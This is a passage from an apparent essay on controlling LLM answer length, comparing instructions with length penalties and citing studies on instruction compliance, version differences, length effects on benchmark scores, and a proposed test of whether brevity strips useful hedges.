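Instructions have one clear advantage over a length penalty because they can vary with the user and the task. A penalty in training pushes every answer in the same direction, but with instructions, one user can ask for a single line and another for a full explanation.

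Written rules can also affect training. OpenAI suspected that its instructions to reward humility had made InstructGPT hedge too much. A rule against caveats could make a model omit necessary ones if raters or automated judges apply it too strictly. Readers can learn what a developer wants from its published rules, but they need tests of the model's answers to know whether the rules worked.

Models don't always follow instructions about length, as Zhang, Das and Zhang found when they asked for the shortest possible answers. The models they tested are now obsolete and their three-token limit was severe, so the results are weak evidence of how well current assistants keep to a one-paragraph limit. Compliance can also weaken over a long session, as it did for some of the models Ding and colleagues tested.

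Guo's tests of system prompts showed that the same instruction can also have different effects on different versions of a model. A developer who has found the right wording for one version should therefore test it again on the next.

Changing the requested length can also affect how good a model appears. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which one model's win rate on AlpacaEval varied between 23% and 29% depending only on the requested length, even though the score adjusts for length. This variation may come partly from a flaw in the adjustment and partly from real differences in the answers.

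Asking a model to be brief could remove useful hedges, just as a length penalty might. A tester could check this by asking the same model questions with known answers at several verbosity settings, then comparing its accuracy, its stated confidence and how often it expresses doubt when it is wrong. The test needs no retraining, so outsiders could run it on commercial assistants as well as open models.
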